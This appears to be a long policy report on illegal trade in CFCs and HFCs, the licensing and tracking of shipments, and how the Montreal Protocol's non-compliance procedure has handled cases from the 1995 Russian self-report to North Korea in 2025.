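European governments had found less evidence of smuggling because they had hardly begun to look for it. Schoon reported that in September 1995 the British government had not yet introduced the regulations that would set penalties for CFC smuggling. An official at the environment department thought there was probably some smuggling, but less than the makers of substitutes claimed. O'Meara reports in *Europe's illegal trade in ozone-altering substances* that a European Union group studying illegal trade disbanded in 1996 for lack of evidence. Yet few owners were converting their equipment, which O'Meara considers as good a sign of a thriving black market as the low prices. Duncan Brack, who later led the 2006 tracking study, warned officials that smuggling would get worse until they made a major arrest.

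A customer's suspicions led to arrests in 1997 over CFCs and halons that a German company, Taifun, had been importing from China. The import papers described the chemicals as R-227, a legal substitute that no Chinese factory was making at the time. Taifun told its buyers that the gas was recycled from German military stocks. A Belgian buyer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the contents tested. The gas had none of the impurities found in used refrigerant, so it had to be new. The buyer told the authorities, who intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam.

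Over three years Taifun had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons. In 2001 its director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. At the prices of the time, $2 a kilogram in China and $35 in Europe, 650 tonnes of CFCs would have earned a gross margin of about $21 million. The fine was about 1 per cent of that margin, although Taifun shared the margin with other traders and may not have sold everything.

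The EU did more damage to the black market by banning the sale and use of CFCs and halons, which it had done by 2001 for all but a few essential uses. The ban made illicit sales easier to spot because a dealer could no longer justify selling a warehouse of CFC-12 by saying that it was recycled or came from old stock. False labels still worked, and Danish refrigeration companies reported finding CFC-12 in cylinders from Lithuania, Poland and Russia that were marked HCFC-22.

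European factories continued to make CFCs for developing countries after the ban, and their owners did not always know where the chemicals went. One of the largest remaining plants, in the Netherlands, sold about 80 per cent of its CFCs to local brokers. The Environmental Investigation Agency found these sales difficult to trace.

### Import and export licences

The original treaty did not require countries to license trade in CFCs, and its negotiators had not expected a black market. In 1995 the parties decided to add a licensing system within two years, and they adopted it in September 1997 as the Montreal Amendment, which took effect in November 1999. Countries that ratify it must license imports and exports of all controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. Including used material mattered because smugglers had exploited the looser rules on it for years.

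A company must get a licence from the environment ministry or a similar office before it ships a controlled chemical. The company tells the office which chemical it wants to move, how much, between which countries and for what purpose. In most countries the office also checks the request against a quota, so that all the licences together stay within the country's treaty limit. When the shipment arrives, customs compares it with the licence. A shipment without a licence is illegal, and customs can seize it without proving where it was really going.

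Licensing both exports and imports should also let governments compare their records. Suppose one country licenses exports of 500 tonnes to a neighbour, and the neighbour records only 300 tonnes arriving. The missing 200 tonnes may have gone to a third country or entered the neighbour's market undeclared, or a clerk may have used the wrong customs code. Someone has to investigate which it was, but they at least know where to start. When the parties adopted the amendment, they said that licensing should help countries cross-check their records in this way.

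Brack and colleagues found that this "almost never takes place". By the end of 2005, 144 countries had some kind of licensing system, including 37 that had not ratified the amendment. But a review of nine developing countries found that only three licensed exports. Some countries issued a licence for each shipment, while others gave a company permission for up to a year, which made it hard to match a licence with a particular container. Governments reported imports to the treaty's secretariat without saying which countries they came from, so the secretariat could not check one country's figures against another's either.

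A UN project made that comparison for East and South-East Asia using customs data. The table gives the examples that Brack and colleagues reproduce.

| Year | Exporter and importer | Exporter's record (tonnes of CFCs) | Importer's record (tonnes of CFCs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | India to Thailand | 3,472 | 877 |
| 2001 | China to Thailand | 308 | 1,653 |
| 2003 | China to Malaysia | 1,288 | 414 |
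| 2003 | China to Philippines | 622 | 412 |
| 2004 | China to Indonesia | 1,529 | 248 |
| 2004 | India to Philippines | 561 | 235 |
| 2004 | Singapore to Malaysia | 801 | 124 |

The project chose these cases because the gaps were large, but the exporter's and importer's records did not match for any pair of countries in any year. In six of the seven rows the exporter recorded more than the importer, as one would expect if goods were entering undeclared. Indonesia is the most suspicious case, because it had licensed only one company to import CFCs while China reported exports to many Indonesian companies. Thailand is harder to interpret. Its customs officers may have recorded some Indian gas as Chinese, but even if all the surplus in the Chinese row came from India, about 1,250 tonnes would still be missing.

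World totals are a misleading guide to smuggling. From 1997 to 2002, countries reported importing 432,587 tonnes of new CFCs but exporting only 377,554. Smuggling past import controls would make recorded imports too low, so the gap most likely arose because many governments were not recording their exports properly. Those missing exports could easily hide a substantial amount of smuggling, because the two errors offset each other in the totals.

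Goods in transit remained outside the system. Dutch customs officers did not routinely inspect them in Rotterdam, and officials in Singapore had no power to inspect CFCs in transit. Re-exports, where goods formally enter a country and then leave, had to be reported but did not show up in the published figures. Singapore reported consuming 6.6 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 2004. Customs data for the same year show that it imported 2,008 tonnes of CFC-12 and exported 2,043 tonnes, not counting its trade with Indonesia.

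Licensing also achieves little if other parts of the government ignore it. Nepal became a smuggling base because it taxed CFC imports at about 5 per cent, while India taxed them at 54 per cent. Containers crossed India under seal, customs opened them in Nepal, and porters took the cylinders back into India, often on handcarts. Much of the gas came from European plants that made it for developing countries' basic domestic needs. Nepal introduced licences in February 2001, with a limit of 26 tonnes for the year. Traders nevertheless held bank letters of credit for 368 tonnes, all opened in a single week that month, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency.

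### The 2006 plan for tracking shipments

The parties asked for the *ODS Tracking* study because smuggling had spread to developing countries after their limits began in 1999. Brack and colleagues put the illegal trade in CFCs at 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year, or 10 to 20 per cent of the legal trade. Part of their evidence is weak. Undercover investigators visited seven Chinese dealers in 2005 and concluded from what they were told that the dealers illegally exported more than 8,000 tonnes a year. The study equates this with about 30 per cent of China's legal exports, but a footnote gives those exports as 7,364 tonnes, which would make the illegal exports larger than the legal ones. Dealers who hoped to win a customer also had a reason to exaggerate. Seizures and market surveys in India and the Philippines support the overall estimate better.

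The study is more persuasive on whether tracking was practical, because the number of shipments was clearly not an obstacle. World imports of CFCs in 2004 would have filled about 2,500 standard containers. Around 100 countries received less than one container a month, and only four received more than 100 a year. Britain's diamond office, which certifies that traded diamonds do not finance wars, issued almost 250 licences a month with a staff of three. That is about 3,000 a year, more than one for every container of CFCs in world trade.

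Brack and colleagues recommended that governments first keep their existing promises to license exports as well as imports, report where exports were going, and compare records for each shipment. A central clearing house could take over the comparison later. In the long run, the parties could license goods in transit and adopt a formal system of prior informed consent, in which an exporter may not ship until the importing government agrees. Brack and colleagues noted that the long-term measures would come too late to matter much for CFCs, which developing countries had to phase out by 2010.

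In 2007 the parties supported the medium- and long-term measures in principle. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), which helped write the recommendations, says the parties then turned to other matters and did not carry out most of them. An informal version of prior consent survived, and licensing officials in 112 countries and the EU now use it to ask each other about planned shipments. The EIA's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) reports that they made 5,834 enquiries in 2023 and 2024, covering about 250,000 tonnes of controlled substances. The group estimates that the system has prevented at least 7,000 tonnes of illegal trade in ten years. But participation is voluntary and most of the world's trade takes place outside the system, so smugglers can choose countries whose officials don't make enquiries.

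### Did licensing work? The case of HFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs and HCFCs as refrigerants in much of the world's cooling equipment. They do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The EU began to cut their supply in 2015, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on worldwide reductions in 2016. HFCs make a useful test because import licensing was already well established when the restrictions began, whereas in 1995 the authorities were devising controls on CFCs after smuggling had started.

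In Europe, licensing did not prevent a large black market in HFCs. After a 2021 investigation, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that smuggled HFCs amounted to 20 to 30 per cent of the legal trade, or up to 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper. In 2022 the refrigerant industry estimated the illegal share at up to 30 per cent of the market. Campaigners and manufacturers both want stricter enforcement, so the true share may be lower, but it is unlikely to be trivial. Recorded seizures in Europe rose from about 250 tonnes in 2023 to 670 tonnes in 2024, and Italy accounted for most of the increase.

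Seizures can be compared only roughly with the estimated illegal trade. A tonne of HFC-134a has the warming effect of 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of R404A, a blend common in supermarket refrigeration, has the effect of 3,922 tonnes. The 670 tonnes seized in 2024 were therefore equivalent to roughly 1 to 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 3 to 9 per cent of the upper estimate for 2021. That is not obviously higher than the share of smuggled CFCs that American customs seized thirty years ago.

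Illegal HFCs now reach buyers by methods similar to those once used for CFCs. In 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency sent undercover investigators to Italian refrigerant dealers. A representative of one distributor said that the business had quota for about 3,200 cylinders a year but sold 6,000 to 7,000, and that the authorities could not detect it. The company rejected the group's findings. Neither it nor its parent company was on the EU's list of quota holders. Other dealers offered new R404A under the name of a different refrigerant, or appeared to be selling new gas as reclaimed. The EU now counts all imported HFCs as new, so labelling new gas as recycled should no longer help get it past the border. But the EU still lets technicians use reclaimed gas in equipment where new R404A is illegal, which gives dealers a reason to relabel new gas as reclaimed once it is inside the EU.

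Export and import records also still disagree. Turkey reported exporting 706 tonnes of HFCs to the EU in 2020, while the EU recorded imports of 160 tonnes from Turkey, according to the trade publication Cooling Post. To address this, the EU has a database that lets customs officers see at once whether an importer has enough quota left. Member states had to connect their customs systems to it from March 2025, but by February 2026 Belgium may have been the only one that had done so.

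A better connection would help only at the border. A company has to show that it has quota when it brings HFCs into the EU, but in most member states nobody further down the supply chain has to prove anything. Once a load is in Bulgaria or Romania, a dealer can sell it in Italy or Germany like any other goods. A 2019 survey of car repair shops in the German state of Hessen found that about a quarter of the HFC-134a in use was illegal, and that 68 per cent of respondents did not know whether quota covered their gas. Germany has required sellers at every stage to document the origin of bulk HFCs since 2021. The Environmental Investigation Agency wants the whole EU to do the same.

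EU law now also requires member states to set maximum fines of at least five times the market value of the goods. The Italian distributor's representative claimed that €200,000 of refrigerant would sell for almost €500,000. At those prices, a fine of five times the sale value would make smuggling unprofitable if the authorities caught one load in ten and imposed the full fine every time. The seizure figures suggest that they catch fewer.

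The trade was still going on at the end of 2026. In August, Greek customs announced that it had seized 1,296 cylinders of refrigerant at the Turkish and North Macedonian borders, on which the smugglers had avoided more than €338,000 in duties and taxes (Katsaros 2026, *ΑΑΔΕ*). In November, Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases* described sellers on Alibaba, Facebook Marketplace and other sites willing to ship HFCs to Europe without asking for the necessary documents.

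American cases have been smaller. A 2020 law requires the United States to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036, and importers need allowances from the EPA. The EPA and customs have jointly reviewed thousands of shipments since 2022. The EPA settled seven cases over illegal HFC imports in the 2025 fiscal year. The head of a Georgia air-conditioning company pleaded guilty in February 2026 to importing refrigerant without allowances, according to the trade news site Refindustry. That case involved 500 cylinders from Peru, less than half of what fits in a standard container.

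Penalties have varied widely. The chemical company Resonac America agreed to pay $416,003, a record at the time, over imports through Los Angeles, according to Scientific American's *Company Accused of Greenhouse Gas Smuggling Hit with Record Fine*. A San Diego man who conspired to smuggle and sell HFCs and HCFCs was sentenced to time served, a year of supervised release and $1,500 in restitution, according to Refindustry's *EIA Highlights Online Sales of Illegal Refrigerants in U.S. Smuggling Case* (2025). It is too early to conclude from these modest cases that American licensing works better than Europe's. The United States started its cuts later, and Europe's illegal trade surged only in 2018, three years into the phase-down, when a sharp cut in supply raised prices.

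## How the non-compliance procedure works

Customs seizures and import licences act on traders, but they do little about a government that lets its factories exceed the limit or never reports how much they made. The Montreal Protocol deals with such governments through its non-compliance procedure, which the parties wrote only after the treaty was in force. The United States had proposed an elaborate procedure late in the 1987 negotiations, but some European delegates suspected a tactic to clutter the agenda, and the treaty included only a short article that put off the details. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how a group of legal experts under Patrick Széll then worked them out. The parties adopted an interim version in 1990 and the final one in 1992.

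### Starting a case

Any party that doubts another's compliance can send a complaint with supporting information to the Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. The Secretariat forwards the complaint to the accused country within two weeks, and that country normally has three months to reply.

The Secretariat can also act on its own by asking a country to explain a possible breach it notices while preparing its reports. If the country doesn't answer within about three months, or the Secretariat can't settle the matter through diplomacy, it must inform the Implementation Committee and the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly conference of all member states.

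A country can also report itself, by explaining why it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts".

Governments were reluctant to accuse each other, and by the end of 1995 no party had filed a complaint against another. The Secretariat knew of some breaches but had never formally asked a country to explain itself under the procedure. The first formal cases came that year from Russia and the four other states that reported themselves. Until then, the committee had received all its business informally. It meets even when no one has opened a case, and the Secretariat began nearly every meeting by reviewing which countries had not sent in their figures.

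### What the committee does, and who decides

The committee's ten members are countries, not independent experts. The parties choose them for two-year terms, with a balance between regions, and a country may serve two terms in a row. The committee usually meets twice a year to hear explanations, examine plans for returning to compliance and make recommendations. It aims for an "amicable" solution that respects the treaty.

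Committee members may not help write recommendations on cases that involve their own country. In July 2026 the members from Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the room while the others discussed those two countries' missing data, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). Campaign groups cannot attend meetings. When one asked to in 1995, the committee refused because members might discuss confidential information. But the committee publishes a report after each meeting.

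The committee can recommend anything from a reminder to a suspension of treaty rights, but only the Meeting of the Parties can make binding decisions. Victor points out that giving the committee that power would have meant rewriting its mandate and the treaty. In 1992 the parties also insisted that they alone could interpret the treaty. The committee's members represent ten governments, so giving it the power to decide would have let those ten judge all the others.

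The parties mostly adopt what the committee proposes. Victor found that they made one significant change to its proposals up to the end of 1995, which was to the export restrictions on Russia. Many recommendations never need a decision by the full conference. Of the thirteen the committee made in July 2026, only three came with a draft decision for the parties. Most of the others asked countries for data, documents or explanations.

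### The indicative list

In 1992 the parties also adopted a list of measures they might take against a country in breach. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, reproduces its three items:

- **A.** Assistance, including money, technology, training and help with collecting data.
- **B.** Cautions.
- **C.** Suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, with or without a time limit. These include rights concerning production, consumption, trade and funding.

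The list includes no fines, and the parties do not have to use any of its measures. They often combine them. In one of UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), the parties addressed Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which had consumed more HFCs than allowed. It kept its right to assistance under item A as long as it worked towards its targets. The parties also cautioned it under item B that they would otherwise consider measures under item C, such as cutting off its supply of HFCs.

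### The trade ban and the money

A threat to suspend rights matters only if a country values those rights. Article 4 of the treaty bars parties from trading in controlled substances with states that have not joined, so a country that stayed out would lose its legal suppliers and customers among the members. Victor considers this threat one reason so many countries joined. A non-member could escape the ban by submitting data showing that it kept to the limits anyway. The committee examined such data from 22 states and accepted 13 of them.

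A member that breaks the rules can keep trading under the treaty until the parties suspend its rights under item C, because the ban does not apply to it automatically.

The treaty also offers developing countries money through its Multilateral Fund. The parties' technical advisers estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Russia and other former communist states could not draw on this fund and turned instead to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund. Werksman explains that the GEF would finance ozone projects in a country with an open non-compliance case only if the committee and the Secretariat endorsed them.

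In 1994 the parties also attached a condition to money from the Multilateral Fund. A developing country would lose its funding if it failed to report its baseline data (the figures for the reference year) within a year after the Fund approved its national programme and started projects to help it collect the data.

The committee invoked this rule in 1995, when it recommended withdrawing Mauritania's status as an Article 5 party because the country had persistently failed to send its baseline data. Mauritania would have lost both the Fund's money and the later deadlines for developing countries. It sent the data within days, when a draft decision was already before the Meeting of the Parties.

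The timing leaves little doubt that the threat worked, but the demand was modest. Mauritania had to compile statistics, a job for which the Fund often paid outside consultants, rather than close a factory. It also later missed another deadline. In July 2026 Mauritania was one of six countries that had recently joined the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement to reduce HFCs, and had not submitted their baseline data on time.

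### Victor's study of the first twelve meetings

To see how the committee spent its time, Victor sorted the discussion in the reports of its first twelve meetings, up to December 1995, into four groups and counted the lines in each. He grouped the discussion by whether it was about data reporting or something else, and whether it was general or about a particular country.

The committee's early discussions were mostly about data reporting in general. From 1993 it spent more time on the data of particular countries, and from late that year it increasingly discussed countries that expected to miss their limits on the chemicals. Line counts measure what the committee talked about, but not whether it changed anything.

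The committee's invitations to countries with missing data are better evidence of that. Victor counts sixteen cases in which it asked a government to come and explain itself.

| Meeting | Countries invited | Sent no delegate | Supplied data at or shortly before the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | 9 | Maldives, Togo, Trinidad and Tobago | Belarus, Iran, Maldives, Syria, Ukraine |
| October 1994 | 7 | Lebanon, Swaziland | Algeria, Iran, Syria |

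Half of the sixteen invitations produced some data. The committee invited Iran and Syria twice each, so it invited fourteen countries in all, six of which supplied data. The Maldives sent its figures but no delegate, which is why Victor counts only four countries as uncooperative.

Victor concludes that the prospect of embarrassment and a fixed date probably made governments report sooner. This pressure worked only where compliance was fairly easy. Some of these countries were already running projects to collect the data and might have reported at about the same time without an invitation.

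In 1995, about half of all parties still had not reported their annual data for 1993. The threat to stop funding did not help with this, because it applied only to baseline data.

### Why governments refused a stronger committee

Norway and some other countries wanted a tougher procedure than the interim one of 1990, and the parties told Széll's group to look for stronger options. The group could agree only on the indicative list. Victor thought in 1996 that the list had not affected any country's behaviour and never would.

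He argues that members would not accept a strong committee because the treaty was so strict. It did not let countries opt out of particular duties when they joined. Many developing countries had joined to escape the trade ban without knowing how they would meet the limits, and they could not be sure that the Fund would always have enough money to help them, so they had good reason to fear a committee that could punish failure. Széll had likewise observed that the stricter a treaty's duties are, the weaker its supervision tends to be.

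From 1990 the United States became less keen on a strong procedure because it did not want the committee to find it in breach over its payments to the Multilateral Fund. It regarded these payments as voluntary, while most other donors considered them binding.

This account draws partly on interviews with participants, and it explains a single treaty; Victor does not claim that it applies to every treaty. He argues that governments can combine strict duties with strict supervision if they negotiate both together. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed on the duties first, so they already knew what they might be punished for when they designed the procedure.

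### Figures that nobody could check

The procedure's main weakness is that it relies on governments' own figures. The committee had the authority to question them, but by the end of 1995 it had never done so. The Secretariat queried figures that looked unreasonable, but its reports to the committee dealt only with missing data. Many observers privately doubted Russia's figures, and Victor writes that there was no independent way to verify them.

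A data correction could affect whether a country qualified for Article 5 status. In 1995, Kuwait and Lebanon were among five developing countries whose reported use of CFCs and halons per person was above the limit for that status. Kuwait then said that its halon figure contained a typographical error. Lebanon disputed the population estimate the Secretariat had used, and the committee advised accepting Lebanon's own. These changes brought both countries back below the limit. The corrections may well have been right, but both governments had a strong interest in making them.

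The parties now demand more evidence from a country that wants to revise its baseline. It must explain the error and supply documents such as invoices, customs records or survey reports. A higher baseline gives the country a higher limit. In November 2025 the parties approved revisions for eleven countries. Nigeria's figure for HFC consumption in 2020, for example, rose from 2.6 million to 13.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

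The committee doesn't accept every request. It found Armenia's evidence insufficient at four meetings in a row. Mali consumed more than four times its HFC limit in 2024. It asked to raise its baseline by 273.5 per cent but offered only signed declarations from importers, and the committee asked for better documents. Even if Mali's limit rose by the full 273.5 per cent, its 2024 consumption would exceed it.

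Trade reporting has also improved since the 2006 study of shipment tracking, when countries did not say where their imports came from. For 2024, exporting countries named the destination of 99 per cent of their reported exports, and importing countries named the source of 72 per cent of their imports. The Secretariat can pass one country's figures to its trading partner for comparison. But documents and trade records are of little use against production that a factory hides from its own government, such as the CFC-11 later traced to eastern China.

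### Help or threats

There are two common explanations for why procedures like this one succeed. The first is that governments usually break treaties because they lack money, staff or information, so help and discussion will bring them back into compliance, while punishment may lead them to hide their problems. Victor cites a 1995 book by Abram and Antonia Chayes as the fullest case for such soft methods. The second explanation is that governments comply when a breach would hurt them more than it helps them, so discussion works only when compliance requires little sacrifice.

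Victor found that the Fund's data-collection projects had done much more to improve data reporting than the committee's questions had. By 1995, every developing country with a long-standing Fund programme had reported its baseline data.

The committee's mild manner also encouraged countries to come forward. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed about half of the $119 million in unpaid contributions to the Fund when they volunteered to discuss their problems with CFCs and halons. The committee did not raise the debts, and Victor suspects that the three might have stayed away if it had.

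When discussion failed, threats were more effective. Mauritania complied only when it was about to lose its status. Russia ignored repeated requests for its baseline data until the committee needed the data to approve the plan on which Russia's funding depended.

In both cases, though, the threat was to withhold aid. The aid paid for compliance and also gave the other parties something to take away. They could not use this threat against a country that received nothing from the Fund, and several such countries were late with their annual data too. Using the threat often was also risky, because a group of developing countries that had lost their funding might have gone on making CFCs outside the treaty.

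The cases from the 1990s mostly involve former communist states, which could apply to the GEF for money. UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002) lists the recommendations on particular countries' compliance, and all those it marks as having led to a decision by the parties concern twelve of these states. These cases are weak evidence of how the procedure would work on a rich country that needed no aid and did not want to comply.

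### The committee in 2025 and 2026

By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported their data for 2024. Most cases of excess consumption before the committee are small. For example, Saint Vincent's excess in 2024 had the warming effect of about 14 tonnes of HFC-134a, less than one shipping container holds.

The committee handled that case flexibly. Saint Vincent first proposed to return to compliance by 2035, which the parties found too slow, and in June 2026 it offered 2027 instead. It had already cut its imports to well below the limit in 2025, but this left too little gas for repairs, so the new plan lets it exceed the limit again in 2026, by about 40 per cent. The committee sent the parties a draft decision to accept the plan. Zambia's apparent breach turned out to be an accounting mistake, because officials had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately.

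Israel, which is not an Article 5 party, reported its own non-compliance. It consumed 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.6, after an emergency order in November 2023 lifted import limits for military and medical uses. Consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025, but the committee still proposed a formal caution, which went to the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026 as a draft decision.

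The committee can do little about a government that does not answer. San Marino should have reported by July 2021 that it had a licensing system for HFCs. It had still not done so five years later, and it ignored an invitation to the July 2026 meeting. The Secretariat confirmed that the committee could not require a country to attend.

In the first half of 2026 the committee was incomplete because the parties had not agreed on five of its ten members. Two Eastern European countries had been competing for one seat. UNEP warned that a vote would mark the parties' first failure to reach consensus in the treaty's history. The parties settled the matter without a vote at an extraordinary meeting that July.

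North Korea is the hardest current case. In 2020 the parties accepted its plan to bring HCFC production and consumption back within the limits by 2023. North Korea missed the plan's 2023 targets by a wide margin and exceeded the treaty limits in 2024. After three cautions, the parties suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and other members in November 2025. UNEP describes this as the first use of item C, 33 years after the parties adopted the list, so UNEP evidently does not count the 1995 restrictions on Russian exports.

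Help and threats can do little in North Korea's case. The country says its plan depended on equipment and technology it never received because of UN Security Council sanctions, which the treaty's bodies cannot lift. The trade suspension may also have little effect, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021.

North Korea's own figures suggest that it was importing HCFCs anyway. It reported consuming 51.43 weighted tonnes in 2024 and producing 21.61. By the treaty's formula, its net imports must have been 29.82 weighted tonnes, or about 540 actual tonnes if all of it was HCFC-22. Either some exporters did not report their sales, or smugglers supplied the gas, or North Korea's figures are wrong. The committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and the Secretariat's representative did not know of any case where it had done so.

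## The 1995 decisions on Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Bulgaria and Poland

After years of cases about missing data, the non-compliance procedure was first tested on production in 1995, when five former communist states reported themselves. Russia mattered most because it was the only major CFC producer in the former Soviet Union, and at least twenty countries in the region depended on it for supplies. The parties refused to extend Russia's deadline but accepted that Russia would miss it, and they tried to limit its exports while it received money to catch up.

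### From a joint request to five separate cases

According to Werksman, Russia first warned the other parties at their sixth annual meeting, in October 1994. In May 1995 it told a working group of the parties, also on behalf of Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, that the five countries might not meet their 1996 obligations. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin followed with a letter dated 26 May. On 24 May the Russian government had issued a decree on its first measures to protect the ozone layer, including controls on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals across the borders of the former Soviet republics.

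According to Victor, the five countries meant to ask the Meeting of the Parties directly for five more years. The Implementation Committee took over the request instead. On 25 August 1995, it decided that the May statement and Chernomyrdin's letter together amounted to a self-report under the non-compliance procedure. Russia had not called them that, but it sent delegates to the committee and did not object.

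The five countries could have bargained as a bloc over a joint request for more time, but a self-report required each government to explain its own failure and produce a plan. Victor thinks the committee was also more likely to judge each case on its facts than the full meeting, which was more political. The self-reports were not entirely voluntary, since money from the Global Environment Facility (GEF) depended on the committee's approval.

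The committee began with Russia, the only large producer of the five and the only one that had not reported its data. It called the decree a first step and asked for production and consumption figures and a timetable. More than three months before the final decision, it also warned Russia that its recommendations could include restrictions on trade between Russia and other industrialised countries.

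The committee heard the other four countries separately on 31 August. A second joint statement, which UNEP reproduces with the minutes, was circulating that week. Poland had dropped out, and Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan had joined, although none of the three belonged to the treaty. The seven countries proposed moving the deadline for ending CFC consumption to 2000, provided consumption did not exceed its 1994 level. Hugo Schally, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the committee, replied that such a general exemption had no legal basis.

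The statement also put the seven countries' production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances at 90 per cent of the base-year level. At that level, the parties among them would already have been far over their limits, since the 1995 ceiling for CFCs was 25 per cent. The figure may have been meant as a fall of 90 per cent. The statement acknowledged that most of the fall came from the economic crisis and not from new technology.

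### How the five countries differed

Poland was closest to compliance. It needed only a small amount of CFC-12 to service existing refrigerators, and it hoped to buy recycled gas abroad. It also asked the parties to approve 100 tonnes of new CFC-12 as an essential use, enough to refill about 400,000 refrigerators at a quarter of a kilogram each. The United States thought technical alternatives existed, and Canada feared a bad precedent even after Poland promised to ask only once. The parties rejected the request, along with Russia's essential-use nominations.

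Bulgaria made no controlled substances but expected to need about 500 tonnes a year from 1996 to 1998, when its limit would be zero. An expert advising the committee thought this very high compared with Poland's needs. The Bulgarian delegate said the figure was a worst case and that help from the GEF could reduce it considerably.

Belarus had no factories that made the chemicals and no plants to recycle them. Ukraine made carbon tetrachloride, another controlled chemical, and Schally called the country a producer. The Ukrainian delegate objected that factories used up the entire output as feedstock. The treaty does not count feedstock, so he said Ukraine's official production was zero. The committee accepted this. The result was convenient for Ukraine, but it was correct under the treaty's definition if the declared use was accurate.

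The table lists the delays that the parties' technical experts predicted in August, as UNEP recorded them, and the outcomes in UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995).

| Country | Role in the trade | Expected delay | Parties' view of 1996 | Conditions in December 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Mainly a consumer | About 2 years | Likely to comply | Report any new doubts |
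| Bulgaria | Consumer only | About 2 years | Might not comply | None; review in 1996 |
| Belarus | Consumer only | About 4 years | Might not comply | Export ban, annual reports, conditional aid |
| Ukraine | Consumer; made feedstock | About 4 years | Might not comply | Export ban, annual reports, conditional aid |
| Russia | Major producer and exporter | About 4 years | Expected not to comply | Export limits, annual reports, conditional aid |

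The parties found all five in compliance for 1995. The finding for Russia was doubtful. Its environment minister had told the committee that only production figures from 1990 onwards were authentic and that the rest were preliminary estimates. Victor notes that some observers believed Russia was already breaking the ban on halons and supplying the black market.

Despite these decisions, three of the five countries kept or gained seats on the protocol's committees. The same meeting kept Bulgaria on the Implementation Committee and elected Ukraine to it for two years. It also gave Russia a seat on the executive committee of the Multilateral Fund, although Russia owed the Fund more than $54 million by April 1996.

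### Russia's arguments for leniency

By November 1995 Russia had reduced its request to four extra years for CFCs and three for halons. Its delegate told the committee that the state could no longer control its chemical industry as it had before 1991. Companies were free to pursue their own interests, and they earned more by exporting recycled gas than by selling it at home. Borders with other former Soviet republics were hard to police. The delegate expected Russia to end all but essential uses by 2000, and essential uses by 2015.

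Schally answered that neither the committee nor the Meeting of the Parties could grant one country a formal grace period. They could only decide how to respond when a country missed the deadline, and how funding bodies should treat it. Werksman points out that Russia got much of what it wanted anyway, because the parties acknowledged that its phase-out would be gradual and continue well beyond 1996. But they set no new legal deadline that another country could later claim for itself.

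The technical experts had considered holding Russia to the deadline and doing nothing more. They thought this might even speed up the phase-out by driving companies that depended on the chemicals out of business. They advised against it because thousands of people across the region could lose their jobs, and because the parties had supported other countries in difficulty.

Russia's weakest argument was that the Soviet Union, not the Russian Federation, had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Werksman explains that when a state breaks up, treaty duties tied to a territory generally pass to the state that takes it over. Russia had also ratified the treaty's 1990 London Amendment within a month of the Soviet Union's dissolution. The 1996 deadline was an adjustment, so it bound Russia automatically. The break-up did create a data problem, because Russia could not collect trade figures for other countries,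 and the committee offered to help with that.

Russia then claimed that the Soviet collapse was "beyond doubt a case of force majeure", an event outside a state's control that makes it impossible to meet its treaty obligations. A related doctrine excuses a state when circumstances have changed fundamentally since it signed. Werksman could not say whether either doctrine would have covered Russia, because courts and scholars disagreed too much about them. The treaty's bodies never examined the question in detail. Russia was not trying to leave the treaty, so Werksman concludes that it used these arguments to win sympathy and make the other parties uneasy.

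The facts complicated the argument too, because the economic collapse had kept Russia within its limits through 1995 by cutting industrial output. The collapse also left the country without money to convert its factories, so it could plausibly explain both Russia's past compliance and its coming breach.

The complaint about unequal treatment had more substance. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs and could draw on the Multilateral Fund, while Russia had to stop in 1996 and pay into the Fund. By some measures Russia's income per person was lower than Brazil's, yet Brazil could receive the Fund's money. Ukraine could have made a similar point, since it reported using less than 0.05 kilograms of controlled substances per person, far below the 0.3-kilogram ceiling for Article 5 parties.

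Russia wanted the parties to recognise a special status for countries moving to a market economy, as the 1992 climate convention did. That convention let them choose a different baseline year and excused them from funding other countries. The technical experts considered reclassifying Russia as a developing country or opening the Multilateral Fund to some former communist states, but the parties did neither. Werksman has some sympathy with Russia's complaint but notes that Russia was also lobbying to join the OECD, an organisation of rich countries.

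### What the parties decided about Russia

In UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, the parties treated the May statement and Chernomyrdin's letter as a self-report, and so approved the committee's handling of the case (paragraphs 1 and 2). They found Russia in compliance for 1995 but expected it to be out of compliance in 1996 (paragraph 3). They also acknowledged its efforts to supply data and stressed that it urgently needed to phase out both production and consumption (paragraphs 4 and 5).

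The sixth paragraph lists the information that Russia had promised:

- evidence of its political commitment to the phase-out plan
- an explanation of how the plan for each industry fitted with the money and administration it needed
- details of how it would reduce production and use step by step
- the measures it would use to enforce the plan, especially the trade rules.

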